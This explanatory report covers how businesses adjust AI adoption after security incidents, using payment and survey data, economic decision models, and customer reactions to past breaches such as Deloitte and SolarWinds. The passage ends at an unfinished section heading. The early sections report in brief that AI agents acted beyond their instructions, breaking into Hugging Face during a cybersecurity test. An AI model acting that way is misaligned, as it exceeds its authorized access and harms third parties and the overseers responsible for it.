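# How organizations respond to prominent AI security incidents in their adoption decisions

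## AI security incidents, adoption decisions and how adoption is measured

An AI security incident is a publicized failure in which an artificial intelligence system or its supplier leaks data, suffers a break-in, or takes harmful actions that nobody authorized. There have been many such incidents since chatbots entered offices in 2023, and business use of AI has grown over the same period. Did the incidents slow that growth, or did buyers accept the risk and carry on? If customers leave a vendor (the company that supplies an AI model or product) after a failure, the vendor has a commercial reason to spend money on preventing the next one. If they stay, the pressure has to come from elsewhere, such as courts, insurers or regulators.

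### Four kinds of incident

In some AI security incidents, an outsider breaks into the vendor's systems. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology. Other incidents come from flaws in the product, such as a ChatGPT bug that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations in March 2023. A customer's staff can also leak data, as when Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. And an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with access to tools, accounts or code, can act outside its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

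Customers have reason to draw different conclusions from each of these events. A break-in at one vendor is vendor-specific news, because it makes that vendor look riskier than its rivals. Samsung's leak could have happened with any company's chatbot, so other firms learned more from it about their own office rules than about OpenAI. Incidents with misbehaving agents are harder to classify. They may show that one developer has poor controls, or they may be category-wide news, which makes every product of the kind look riskier and leaves customers with no safer supplier to switch to.

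### The decisions an incident can change

"Adoption" covers four decisions by the buyer, the organization that pays for an AI product and uses it: whether to use AI at all, whose product to use, how much to use it, and what permissions to give it. Permissions determine what an agent may access and do without a person's approval, such as whether it may only read a company's code or also change it.

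After an incident, an organization can ban the product, pause it while the security team investigates, switch to another vendor, restrict it to certain teams or kinds of data, add controls such as activity logs and human sign-off, or do nothing. Banning every chatbot reverses the decision to use AI, but banning one while allowing a competitor's only changes the supplier.

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent. After news of a break-in by such agents, the bank cuts the agent off from live customer systems and has a person approve every change. These limits greatly reduce the damage an agent could do at the bank, but the bank still uses AI, still pays the same vendor and may well pay the same amount. It would be accurate to report that adoption did not fall, but this would give readers little idea of how the bank responded.

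### Counting payments

Payment data provide the quickest evidence. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts a business as an adopter in any month when that business pays for an AI product or service. It identifies these payments from merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills. Its sample includes more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), puts the share of adopters at 56.8 percent for October 2026, with 44.8 percent paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent paying OpenAI. The vendor figures add up to more than the total because many firms pay both. A firm that moves nine-tenths of its work to a rival but keeps a few seats with its old supplier still counts as a customer of both.

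Ramp acknowledges that its data miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which republishes the data, notes in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) that they also miss AI features built into other software. If a company cancels its subscription after an incident but staff carry on with their own accounts, the payments data will show a lost customer even though the company's exposure has, if anything, grown. The data can also err in the other direction, because a company that bars its staff from a tool but keeps its subscription still counts as an adopter. In its first account of the method, Ramp (2025) also called it "a fair criticism" that its customers may be more likely than other firms to buy AI.

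The number of firms paying a vendor is also a weak guide to its income. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of revenue to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, compared with a median of about $10,200 among the top 1 percent. OpenAI could lose hundreds of small customers with little effect on its revenue, or lose one very large customer with no visible effect on the adoption rate. Ramp also publishes spending per employee, which is often a better measure of commercial pressure.

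Some payment measures cannot show when firms stop paying for AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* defines an adopter as a firm that has ever paid for an AI service, so the number of adopters can never fall. The bank separately counts "users", firms that pay during a given period, and only that count could reflect cancellations.

### Asking firms

The U.S. Census Bureau measures AI adoption by surveying businesses rather than tracking payments. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million businesses and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each is surveyed once every twelve weeks. The main question is whether the business used AI in any of its business functions during the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses did so from December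 2025 to early May 2026. The figure had reached 25.0 percent by the survey period ending November 1, 2026, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

This survey is the best source for American business as a whole, but it is poorly suited to detecting reactions to news. A company could ban a chatbot for a month and lift the ban before its next questionnaire arrived. Consecutive surveys also go to different firms, which adds noise. In Kent Applied's table, for example, the national share drops from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February 2026 and returns to 18.9 percent a month later. An incident would need a large effect to be distinguishable from that noise.

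The wording of the Census Bureau's question has also changed twice. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it widened the question to any business function, the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) attributes the rise to the new question, not to a surge in use. On October 19, 2026, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first result under that wording was 24.2 percent, down from 24.6. Researchers would have to rule out the questionnaire change as the cause before attributing this drop to a security incident.

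Executive surveys give the highest adoption figures. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89 percent of respondents said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one business function. A single marketing team that drafts copy with a chatbot would meet that definition. On a stricter measure, 44 percent of respondents whose organizations use AI said it was scaling across the enterprise. McKinsey collected the responses between May 4 and June 8, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the next edition would be the first that could reflect it.

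### Why the figures run from a fifth to nine in ten

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from whom the researchers count. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison of the three sources, notes that McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work in 97 countries and that 36 percent of them are at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census sample resembles the population of US businesses, most of which are tiny. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more account for 56 percent of employment. Large firms use AI more, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment than when each firm counts equally.

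Allen compared the Census figure of 18 percent at the end of 2025 with the 78 percent from an employment-weighted survey of American executives, and judged that sampling and units of analysis were probably the biggest cause of the difference. That may overstate the effect of weighting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, applied employment weights to the Bureau's survey from about the same time and got 32 percent, so weighting accounts for about 14 points of the 60-point gap. The rest must come from differences in samples, question wording and respondents. Wording clearly has a large effect, given what happened when the Bureau changed a few words in 2025. So does the choice of respondent. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69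 percent of firms actively use AI, although the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

Allen also suggests that firms may have under-reported their use of generative AI in its first years because security worries made it awkward to admit, and that more recently executives may feel pressure to say they use it. If so, a bad incident could lower the number of firms that report using AI without changing how any of them actually uses it.

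The three sources also differ in which of the buyer's decisions they can register.

| Source | Whether to use AI | Whose product | How much | What permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Any payment in the month | Payments to each vendor | Spending per employee | No figure |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Use in the past two weeks | No figure | Number of business functions, in an occasional supplement | No figure |
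| Tinkoff and colleagues | Regular use, once a year | No figure | Experimenting, piloting or scaling | Only whether the firm is working to prevent unauthorized actions |

The last column is the weak one, and it covers the change the bank made in the example above. The closest thing to a public measure of how freely companies let AI run comes from *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), which looks at when businesses use tokens, the units of text by which vendors meter their models. Agents working around the clock would also run on weekends, but Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Employees still seem to start and supervise most of the work. But the timing of use is only a rough proxy for permissions, since an agent that a programmer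 starts during working hours may have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

### The missing comparison

None of these sources shows what buyers would have done without the incident. Ramp's overall rate rose by one percentage point in October 2026. Suppose it would have risen by 1.5 points without some piece of bad news. In a sample of 85,000 firms, about 425 would then have delayed or cancelled a purchase because of the news, but the published rate would still have risen.

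To estimate how much an incident reduced adoption, a researcher needs a comparison group. Rival vendors are the obvious choice, and they work fairly well when the news concerns one company. However, a customer who switches to a rival lowers the affected vendor's adoption and raises the rival's, so the gap between the two overstates the loss. When the news deters buyers from the whole category, adoption of the rivals' products falls too, and the comparison shows little or no effect.

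A fall in measured adoption should be interpreted with the same caution. Ramp's adoption rate fell from 42.5 to 42 percent between May and June 2025, and Holmes, in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*, suggested that companies were shopping for the cheapest chatbot. Changes in method can shift measured rates by more than that half-point. When Ramp improved its tracking of payments for Google's models, its estimate of Google's adoption rate rose from between 1 and 2 percent to about 4 percent, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

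### Where the lists of incidents come from

The record of AI incidents is also distorted by its reliance on published reports. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose human editors admit a case only when at least one published report supports it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Under the database's editorial guide, editors file a later article about the same event as another report, not a new incident, so the number of reports on a case roughly indicates how much attention it drew. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, instead uses software to compile its incident monitor from news articles. The monitor listed about 14,857 incidents and hazards by mid-May 2026. The OECD observes that incidents have been shrinking as a share of all AI news even as they seem to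 get more coverage.

Incident totals include malicious use of AI as well as system failures. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another human-reviewed collection. It attributed 198 to malicious use, much of it deepfakes, and only 19 to weakness against adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a system misbehave. Few of the deepfake cases would lead a company to reconsider its software supplier.

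Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood events are probably over-reported. Faults in design and development are probably under-reported, partly because companies don't have to publish the results of their own testing, and workers who use AI without permission have good reason to hide it. Among the incidents that concern buyers, staff leaks and failures that vendors catch internally will therefore be scarce in the databases, while a spectacular break-in will appear with dozens of articles attached.

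Public reports of AI security incidents can make buyers' reactions look stronger or weaker than they are. Prominent incidents are the most likely to provoke a response, so a sample of them will exaggerate how buyers react to an ordinary failure. But companies seldom announce that they have tightened an agent's permissions, so press reports can miss such reactions. Studies also need to distinguish when an incident happened from when it became public. The intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system took place in 2023 but became public in 2024, so a search for customers who left over it in 2023 would find none.

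## How a company weighs an incident against the value of the product

After an AI security incident, a buyer thinks the product could do more harm, though it saves as much labor as before. Economists have long modeled this kind of trade-off. A 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, which Krutilla et al. (2021) call "foundational", weighs security spending against expected damage.

Suppose a company uses an agent that saves it $2 million a year in labor, and a serious incident involving the agent would cost it $20 million. Before the news, the company put the chance of such an incident at 2 percent a year, for an expected annual loss of $0.4 million (2 percent of $20 million). After the news, it puts the chance at 6 percent, which raises the expected loss to $1.2 million. The agent's net value falls by half, from $1.6 million to $0.8 million a year, but is still positive. The company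 would be better off dropping the agent only if the chance rose above 10 percent, where the expected loss would exceed the $2 million benefit.

The threshold depends heavily on what the agent does. An agent worth only $0.5 million a year, with the same access and the same potential for damage, stops being worth the risk at 2.5 percent. The same news could therefore lead a company to drop its marginal uses of AI but keep its main one.

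This calculation assumes that a company loses nothing by stopping, which is seldom true. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, polled 500 American executives about their dependence on AI vendors. According to Pipeline, only 6 percent said they could stop using their main vendor without disruption, and 47 percent said at least one key business function would break. Zapier has an interest in such findings, but any real loss from stopping raises the threshold above 10 percent.

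### Restricting the agent

The company could instead require a person to approve the agent's riskier actions. If this control costs $0.2 million a year and brings the chance of an incident back to 2 percent, the agent is worth $1.4 million a year after subtracting the expected loss and the cost of the control. That is more than the $0.8 million a year from carrying on as before, or the zero from stopping.

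The same control would hardly have been worth buying before the news, because cutting a 2 percent risk by two-thirds saves about $0.27 million a year, barely more than the control costs. At 6 percent, the same cut saves $0.8 million. The control also lets the company accept much more risk before giving up the agent, which is now worth using until the chance of an incident, before the control's effect is counted, reaches 27 percent.

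Real companies can also choose how widely to use AI. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that picks its level of deployment, α, and its security spending, d, to maximize

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well the firm's own processes suit it, and λ is how severe the damage from a successful attack would be. The first two terms give the productivity gain, which grows more slowly as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss, which is the chance of a successful attack, α/(α + d), times the damage. Wider deployment raises both the chance and the damage. When λθ exceeds 1, some security spending is worthwhile and the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

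When μ = 2 and λ = 2, doubling capability from 1 to 2 leads the firm in the model to cut deployment from 1.17 to 1, whereas a firm with no security worries would raise it from 3 to 4. Halving λ, by limiting how far damage can spread, then raises the firm's best level of deployment from 1 to 2.17. If λ reaches μ + 1, the firm does best to use no AI at some levels of capability.

The result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems more access. Choi notes that the effect weakens or disappears where firms grant each system only the access its task needs. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74 percent of organizations gave agents more privileges than necessary, so there is probably still a good deal of room to tighten access at little expense.

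Some evidence suggests that firms limit where AI is used rather than ban it. Black Duck, a software security company, assessed 111 organizations in 2025 and found 12 percent more teams ranking risks to decide where AI-written code may be used, according to TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*.

### Moving to another vendor

Suppose a rival sells an equally useful agent, and the company estimates a 4 percent chance of an incident with it. Switching would save $0.4 million a year in expected losses. If switching costs $1 million, the company needs two and a half years to recover the money, and it can't be confident that the rival will still be safer by then.

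With the control in place, the case for moving is much weaker. If the control removes two-thirds of the risk at either vendor, the chance falls to 2 percent at the current vendor and about 1.3 percent at the rival. Moving then saves only about $0.13 million a year, so the company needs seven and a half years to recover the $1 million.

| Response (illustrative, $ million) | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected loss | Yearly cost of control | Net value per year | One-off cost |
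|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 6% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Add the control | 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Switch | 4% | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Switch and add the control | 1.3% | 0.27 | 0.2 | 1.53 | 1.0 |
| Stop | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying controls gives a company less reason to leave a vendor. If the company checks the agent's actions itself, it depends less on the vendor's care and gains less from switching to a more careful vendor. After an incident, customers could spend much more on security and demand tougher contract and audit terms without any of them leaving. Break-ins at the vendor are a partial exception, because a customer's approval rules can't stop an intruder from reading data the vendor already holds. Differences between vendors therefore matter more in these cases.

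All this assumes that the incident reveals a weakness specific to one vendor. If every vendor shares the weakness, the company should use the 6 percent figure for the rival too, and the saving from switching disappears. Access to company data may be a weakness of this kind. At a Cisco event in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of balancing data security against the usefulness of AI models, "I don't think anyone has a great answer to this yet". When a weakness is shared, a company can still restrict its agents or stop using them.

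### How large the switching costs are

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics literature, says a product has switching costs if a customer buys it repeatedly and would find it costly to change sellers. High switching costs make it harder for customers to respond when a supplier gets worse. For AI products, these costs increasingly come from what a company has built around the model. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* argues that a company's data may be portable while its workflows, permissions and agent behavior are not.

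Executives seem to underestimate how hard it is to change AI vendors until they try. In Zapier's poll, 89 percent believed they could do it within four weeks. Two-thirds had attempted a migration, and 58 percent of those said it failed or took significantly more effort than expected. *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, draws on a survey of 1,000 executives. Of those who had switched or tried to in the past two years, 75 percent called it difficult. They blamed moving the data, testing the new model, meeting compliance rules and technical lock-in. IBM sells products for managing several AI suppliers, so it too benefits from concern about lock-in.

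Market data are harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled roughly 80 percent of the tokens there. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90 percent as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. But changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, so customers may have thought the better models were worth the higher price.

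Companies do sometimes switch models. The same paper reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and attributes the move to cost. A manager can see a price difference on every bill but has to estimate a difference in safety and defend that estimate. Companies may therefore need to expect a larger saving from better security than from a lower price before they switch.

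Switching vendors costs much less when a second one is ready. If preparation cut the cost in the example from $1 million to $0.2 million, the company would recover that cost in six months without the control and in a year and a half with the control. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that software for routing requests between models may lower switching costs over time. In IBM's survey, 72 percent of executives said they would accept a 20 percent cost increase to keep several vendors. But among the reasons IBM found for companies actually having several, deliberate risk reduction came last, behind causes such as departments buying separately. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms were using several models but most still concentrated their use on one. So a company that pays two vendors may still have no working replacement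 for its main one.

### How much one incident should change the estimate

In the example, the company tripled its estimate of the risk after one piece of news. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) offers a way to think about whether this was reasonable. It compares an investor's belief to an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of black marbles is the estimated chance of a bad outcome. Each new observation adds a marble of the matching color. The total number of marbles shows how much evidence the investor already has.

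Each marble stands for one company using such an agent for one year. If the 2 percent estimate is based on 50 marbles, one of them black, another incident raises it to 2 in 51, or 3.9 percent. If it is based on 500 marbles, ten of them black, another incident raises it only to 2.2 percent. A single incident can raise the estimate to 6 percent only if the urn held fewer than 24 marbles, so a buyer that reacts this strongly had very little evidence to begin with.

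News coverage includes companies that had incidents and leaves out those that didn't. If 1,000 companies used similar agents last year and 20 had serious incidents, the rate was 2 percent, however famous one of the 20 became. A buyer that already expected about 20 incidents learns almost nothing from reading about one of them.

Some incidents deserve more weight because they may reveal a type of failure that the buyer hadn't considered, or careless practices that affect all of a vendor's customers. Older evidence also goes out of date as vendors replace their models, so a buyer of AI can rarely build up a record of comparable events as an insurer of warehouses might. It isn't always clear which events are comparable, either. After the Hugging Face break-in, a company that uses an agent to process invoices has to judge how far the behavior of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test predicts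 how its own agent will behave.

### Waiting for more information

A company that hasn't yet installed the agent can also wait. Bernanke's rule is to commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from committing, which is the probability that the commitment is a mistake times the size of that mistake.

Suppose installation costs $1.5 million, which the company can't recover, and investigators will report on the incident in three months. The company sees a one-in-five chance that the report will put the yearly risk at 15 percent, and otherwise expects it to be 3.75 percent, for an average of 6 percent. The company should wait, because waiting gives up a quarter of a year's net value, or $0.2 million, while installing now carries a one-in-five chance of wasting $1.5 million, an expected cost of $0.3 million.

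Only the possible bad news matters, because after good news the company would go ahead anyway. Bernanke also points out that uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will soon shrink. If no report is coming, a pause just loses money. The human-approval control also weakens the case for waiting, because the company would have little reason to regret installing the agent even if the risk turned out to be 15 percent. The control would cut that risk to 5 percent, leaving the agent worth $0.8 million a year, enough to cover the installation cost in under two years.

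The installation cost also gives companies that already use the agent a reason to keep it. Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) observes that firms hold back from investing until prices are well above their costs, but also stay in business for long periods while making losses. At an 11 percent risk, the company loses $0.2 million a year on the agent. It may still keep the agent if it expects the risk to fall, because restarting later could mean paying for installation again. New buyers may hold off even when the agent looks profitable. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found in simulations that it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost. An incident is therefore more likely to slow new purchases than to cause cancellations.

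A company can run a pilot while it delays full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting for a firm that doesn't know how good future AI will be. Greater uncertainty, with the same average outcome, makes both piloting and waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, models progress in AI, not security incidents, but the same reasoning applies to incidents if the pilot keeps the agent away from live systems. TechTarget reports that speakers at the Cisco event named security as the main obstacle to moving AI from trials into everyday operation. Cisco sells security products, but a company following Tewari's advice would also keep AI in trials while it was unsure about security.

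### Competitors and peers

Competition raises the cost of delay. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a review of the economics literature, describes two ways to model a rival's entry. If the firm anticipates the entry, it acts like a steady extra cost of waiting. If the entry is random, the firm risks a sudden drop in profit. If the company in the example expects to lose another $0.15 million to competitors during the three-month wait, delay costs $0.35 million and it should install the agent now. No company would fall behind if all its competitors paused too, but it can't count on that, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to do the same.

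Companies also watch what their peers do. A buyer with little evidence of its own may reasonably assume that a large bank with a big security team knows something it doesn't. But the bank may be watching its peers too, in which case fifty companies that keep using a product provide much less evidence than fifty separate investigations. Farrell and Klemperer explain that buyers also have an incentive to "herd" when a product becomes more useful as others adopt it. A popular agent may have more trained users and more compatible software, which gives customers a practical reason to stay after an incident.

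Concern for their reputations can also lead managers to imitate each other. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers put off abandoning failed projects because doing so reflects badly on them. When a shock hits the whole industry and ends some good projects as well, managers can abandon the bad ones and "blend in with the crowd". A widely reported AI incident could provide such cover. Some of the cancellations that followed would then be of projects that were already failing, so attributing them all to security fears would overstate the incident's effect.

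### The executive and the security chief

The analysis so far treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the benefit and the blame usually go to different people. Suppose the head of operations gets full credit for the $2 million in savings and would take a tenth of the blame for a $20 million loss. The agent looks worthwhile to that executive however likely an incident is. The security chief gets no credit for the savings but would have to answer for the failure, so any risk seems too high.

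Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) offers some support for the first half of this picture. In the survey it covers, top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to prefer speed to AI security controls. However, the survey did not compare executives with security chiefs.

Security controls are a natural compromise, since the operations head keeps most of the savings and the security chief gets a lower risk. A prominent incident probably gives the security chief more influence for a while, even if it adds little evidence about the risk, because ignoring a widely reported warning is hard to defend afterwards.

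### Large losses, unknown probabilities and banned tools

Expected loss is a poor guide when a company couldn't survive the actual loss. If the chance of an incident is 6 percent a year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 27 percent. Even at 2 percent a year, it is nearly 10 percent. A firm with $500 million in the bank can absorb a $20 million loss, but a firm with $15 million would probably fail, so it might sensibly refuse an agent that would be profitable on average. Choi therefore treats the expected-value calculation as a lower bound on the security cost to risk-averse firms.

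A company may also care too little about very large losses. The owners of the $15 million firm would lose no more from a $200 million disaster than from a $20 million one. A company considers harm to third parties (people who are neither the vendor nor its customers) only if it expects to pay for that harm.

The probabilities are guesses, because no buyer has the records to distinguish a 4 percent risk from a 6 percent one. This makes the case for switching especially fragile. The case for controls depends less on exact figures. A control that costs $0.2 million and removes two-thirds of the risk pays for itself whenever the original chance of an incident is above 1.5 percent. A company that can only place the risk between 2 and 25 percent can therefore tell that the control is worth buying, even if it can't tell whether an agent without it is worth having. The company must still be right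 about how well the control works, which is often a guess too.

A ban reduces risk only if employees obey it. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools their employers have banned. If the company in the example bans its agent and staff turn to personal accounts that carry half the original 6 percent risk, the expected loss is $0.6 million a year, more than the $0.4 million it would have faced by keeping the agent under control. The case against a ban is weaker for an agent with access to live systems, because an employee with a personal chatbot can leak a customer file but usually can't let the chatbot delete the customer database.

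## What customers did after earlier software and cloud breaches

If switching vendors costs much more than adding controls, most customers should stay after an incident. Most did stay after earlier breaches at retailers, websites, a software company and an accounting firm, and many of those who changed their behavior returned to their old habits within months. But breached companies had more trouble winning new customers, and firms that lost money because a supplier's systems failed often looked for another supplier.

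### Shoppers and app users

Much of the detailed evidence concerns consumers, because shops and apps record every purchase. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used transaction records from a multichannel retailer to compare how spending changed after the announcement among customers whose information was exposed and those whose information was not. Spending fell significantly among the exposed customers, who also moved some purchases from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels. Customers who had bought more from the retailer in the past reacted less.

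A shopper who changes channels avoids the part of the business that failed but keeps buying from the same seller, much like the bank that restricted its coding agent. Comparing customers whose data was exposed with those whose data was safe may understate the breach's full effect, because the second group may have cut their spending too.

*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examines a breach at a food delivery platform in India that exposed names, email addresses and passwords but no payment information. Digital payments immediately fell by 9 percent relative to cash payments, but the difference had disappeared three months later. Few customers left, and the number joining hardly changed. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that customers valued convenience more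 than they feared the security risk.

A website for people seeking extramarital affairs should be a harder test, since its users had much more to lose than a password. The hackers took every user's data, which left no unaffected users for comparison. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg instead compared people at the same stage of membership. Someone in their tenth week on the site when the news broke, for example, could be compared with earlier members whose tenth week came before the breach. The researchers then used machine learning to match users with similar activity histories.

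The table shows the estimated change in the share of users who did each thing in the weeks after the announcement, in percentage points.

| Activity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

The rush to delete photos lasted a week. The paper describes "hints" of a return to normal by the third week, but by then searches had not recovered at all, and messages, which brought in the company's income, had recovered only a little. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether users gradually left later. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) reports that the sample was 43,000 paying male users in the United States and calls the average drop in activity surprisingly modest given the kind of site and the amount of press coverage.

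Hotel guests came back fairly quickly too. Molitor's *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements* examines a hospitality company whose breach exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

Studies of many companies at once find larger losses. After a breach of customers' personal data, a company's annual sales growth falls by an average of 3.2 percentage points, according to *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A company that would have grown by 10 percent would still grow by nearly 7 percent. A two-month dip would have to cut sales by about 19 percent to reduce the year's sales by 3.2 percent. The Indian platform's shift toward cash was only 9 percent, and cash customers were still ordering. So either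 some breaches cause much deeper dips than the case studies found, or the losses last longer.

In a study of 45 companies between 2002 and 2018, *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (Makridis, 2021) found that the estimated value of a company's reputation rose by 26 to 29 percent after an average breach but fell by 5 to 9 percent after the largest and most prominent breaches. FDD (2020), a Washington policy institute, attributes the positive effects to media exposure, which makes a company more familiar. I am skeptical that a breach improves a company's standing by a quarter, because companies whose breaches make the news may already have had rising reputations.

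In contrast to Makridis, *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) found that unexpected breaches reduce the value of both a company's brand and its shares. The two studies do agree that prominent incidents damage reputations. Makridis found the effects mainly in industries that sell to consumers, so they may not apply to a vendor that sells to other businesses.

### Business customers who stayed, and those who never signed

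*Are B2B Data Breaches Concerning?* surveyed 606 business buyers and found that those who felt exposed by a breach at a major supplier said they trusted that supplier less and were more inclined to switch. Such statements are a poor guide to behavior. In a 2016 survey of 2,000 American consumers, 76 percent said they would "move away" from companies with a high record of data breaches, but the purchase records above show no drop close to that size.

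Accounting offers an unusually good record of what business customers do, because listed American companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days when they dismiss their auditor. From late 2016 to March 2017, hackers had access to the email system of Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, through an administrator's account that lacked two-step login. Deloitte discovered the intrusion that March, but the public learned of it only when *The Guardian* reported it in September. *The Stock Market and Audit Market Effects of Data Security Breach* (Tanyi and Watson, 2019) compared Deloitte with the other three large firms before and after the news.

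Deloitte's existing clients were no more likely to dismiss it than before the breach, and they paid about the same fees. But companies looking for a new auditor were less likely to choose Deloitte, and those that did paid significantly lower fees in the first year. Deloitte's retention rate, the share of existing clients it kept, would not have shown either of these losses.

New clients had more freedom to react than existing ones, which would have had to pay a new auditor to learn their business if they switched. A company already choosing among auditors could avoid Deloitte, or ask it for a discount, at no extra cost. Tanyi and Watson also suggest that Deloitte reassured its existing clients by insisting that the breach had affected only a few of them.

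The finding about existing clients is uncertain because the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase in dismissals. Companies dismissed their auditors in only about 4 percent of the company-years in the sample, and only about 6 percent of the sample came after the breach. A later version of the research, *Cybersecurity breach at a Big 4 accounting firm* (Litt and Tanyi, 2023), used data from 2014 to 2019 and reported wider damage. After the breach, clients and existing shareholders became less likely to approve of Deloitte as auditor, and Deloitte charged lower fees.

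SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, is a closer parallel to an AI vendor. On December 14, 2020, it announced that attackers had compromised its Orion software platform and its internal systems. The attack also reached many of its best-known customers. More than 90 percent of customers had historically renewed their maintenance contracts, and in February 2021 the company expected the rate to fall to the low or middle 80s. The first-quarter rate was 87 percent, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*. The chief financial officer, Barton Kalsu, said federal customers were renewing too, though the company was having to work "a little bit harder" with them.

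The rate stayed close to that level for the rest of the year. SolarWinds (2021) told investors it was about 88 percent in the third quarter and 89 percent over the previous twelve months, which included the last quarter of 2020, mostly before the announcement. For 2021 as a whole, all of it after the attack, SolarWinds put the rate at 88 percent. The breach was notorious, but it seems to have led only a few extra customers in every hundred to leave.

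Renewals probably make SolarWinds customers look more forgiving than they were. A maintenance contract typically covers support and updates, including security fixes, so a customer that was worried about the attack but couldn't replace the software quickly had a good reason to renew. SolarWinds' revenue in the fourth quarter of 2021 was $186.7 million, above its forecast of $180 million to $184 million, but this is also weak evidence of forgiveness because SolarWinds had already accounted for the attack when it made the forecast.

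New license sales fell much further than renewals, to $29.2 million in the third quarter of 2021, about 26 percent less than a year earlier. SolarWinds attributed about 11 points of the decline to customers buying subscriptions instead, and the remaining 15 points, or roughly $6 million, to the attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, without separating the two. But the pandemic was already depressing sales in the third quarter of 2020, so the attack may account for much of that $6 million.

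### When a supplier's failure stops its customers' work

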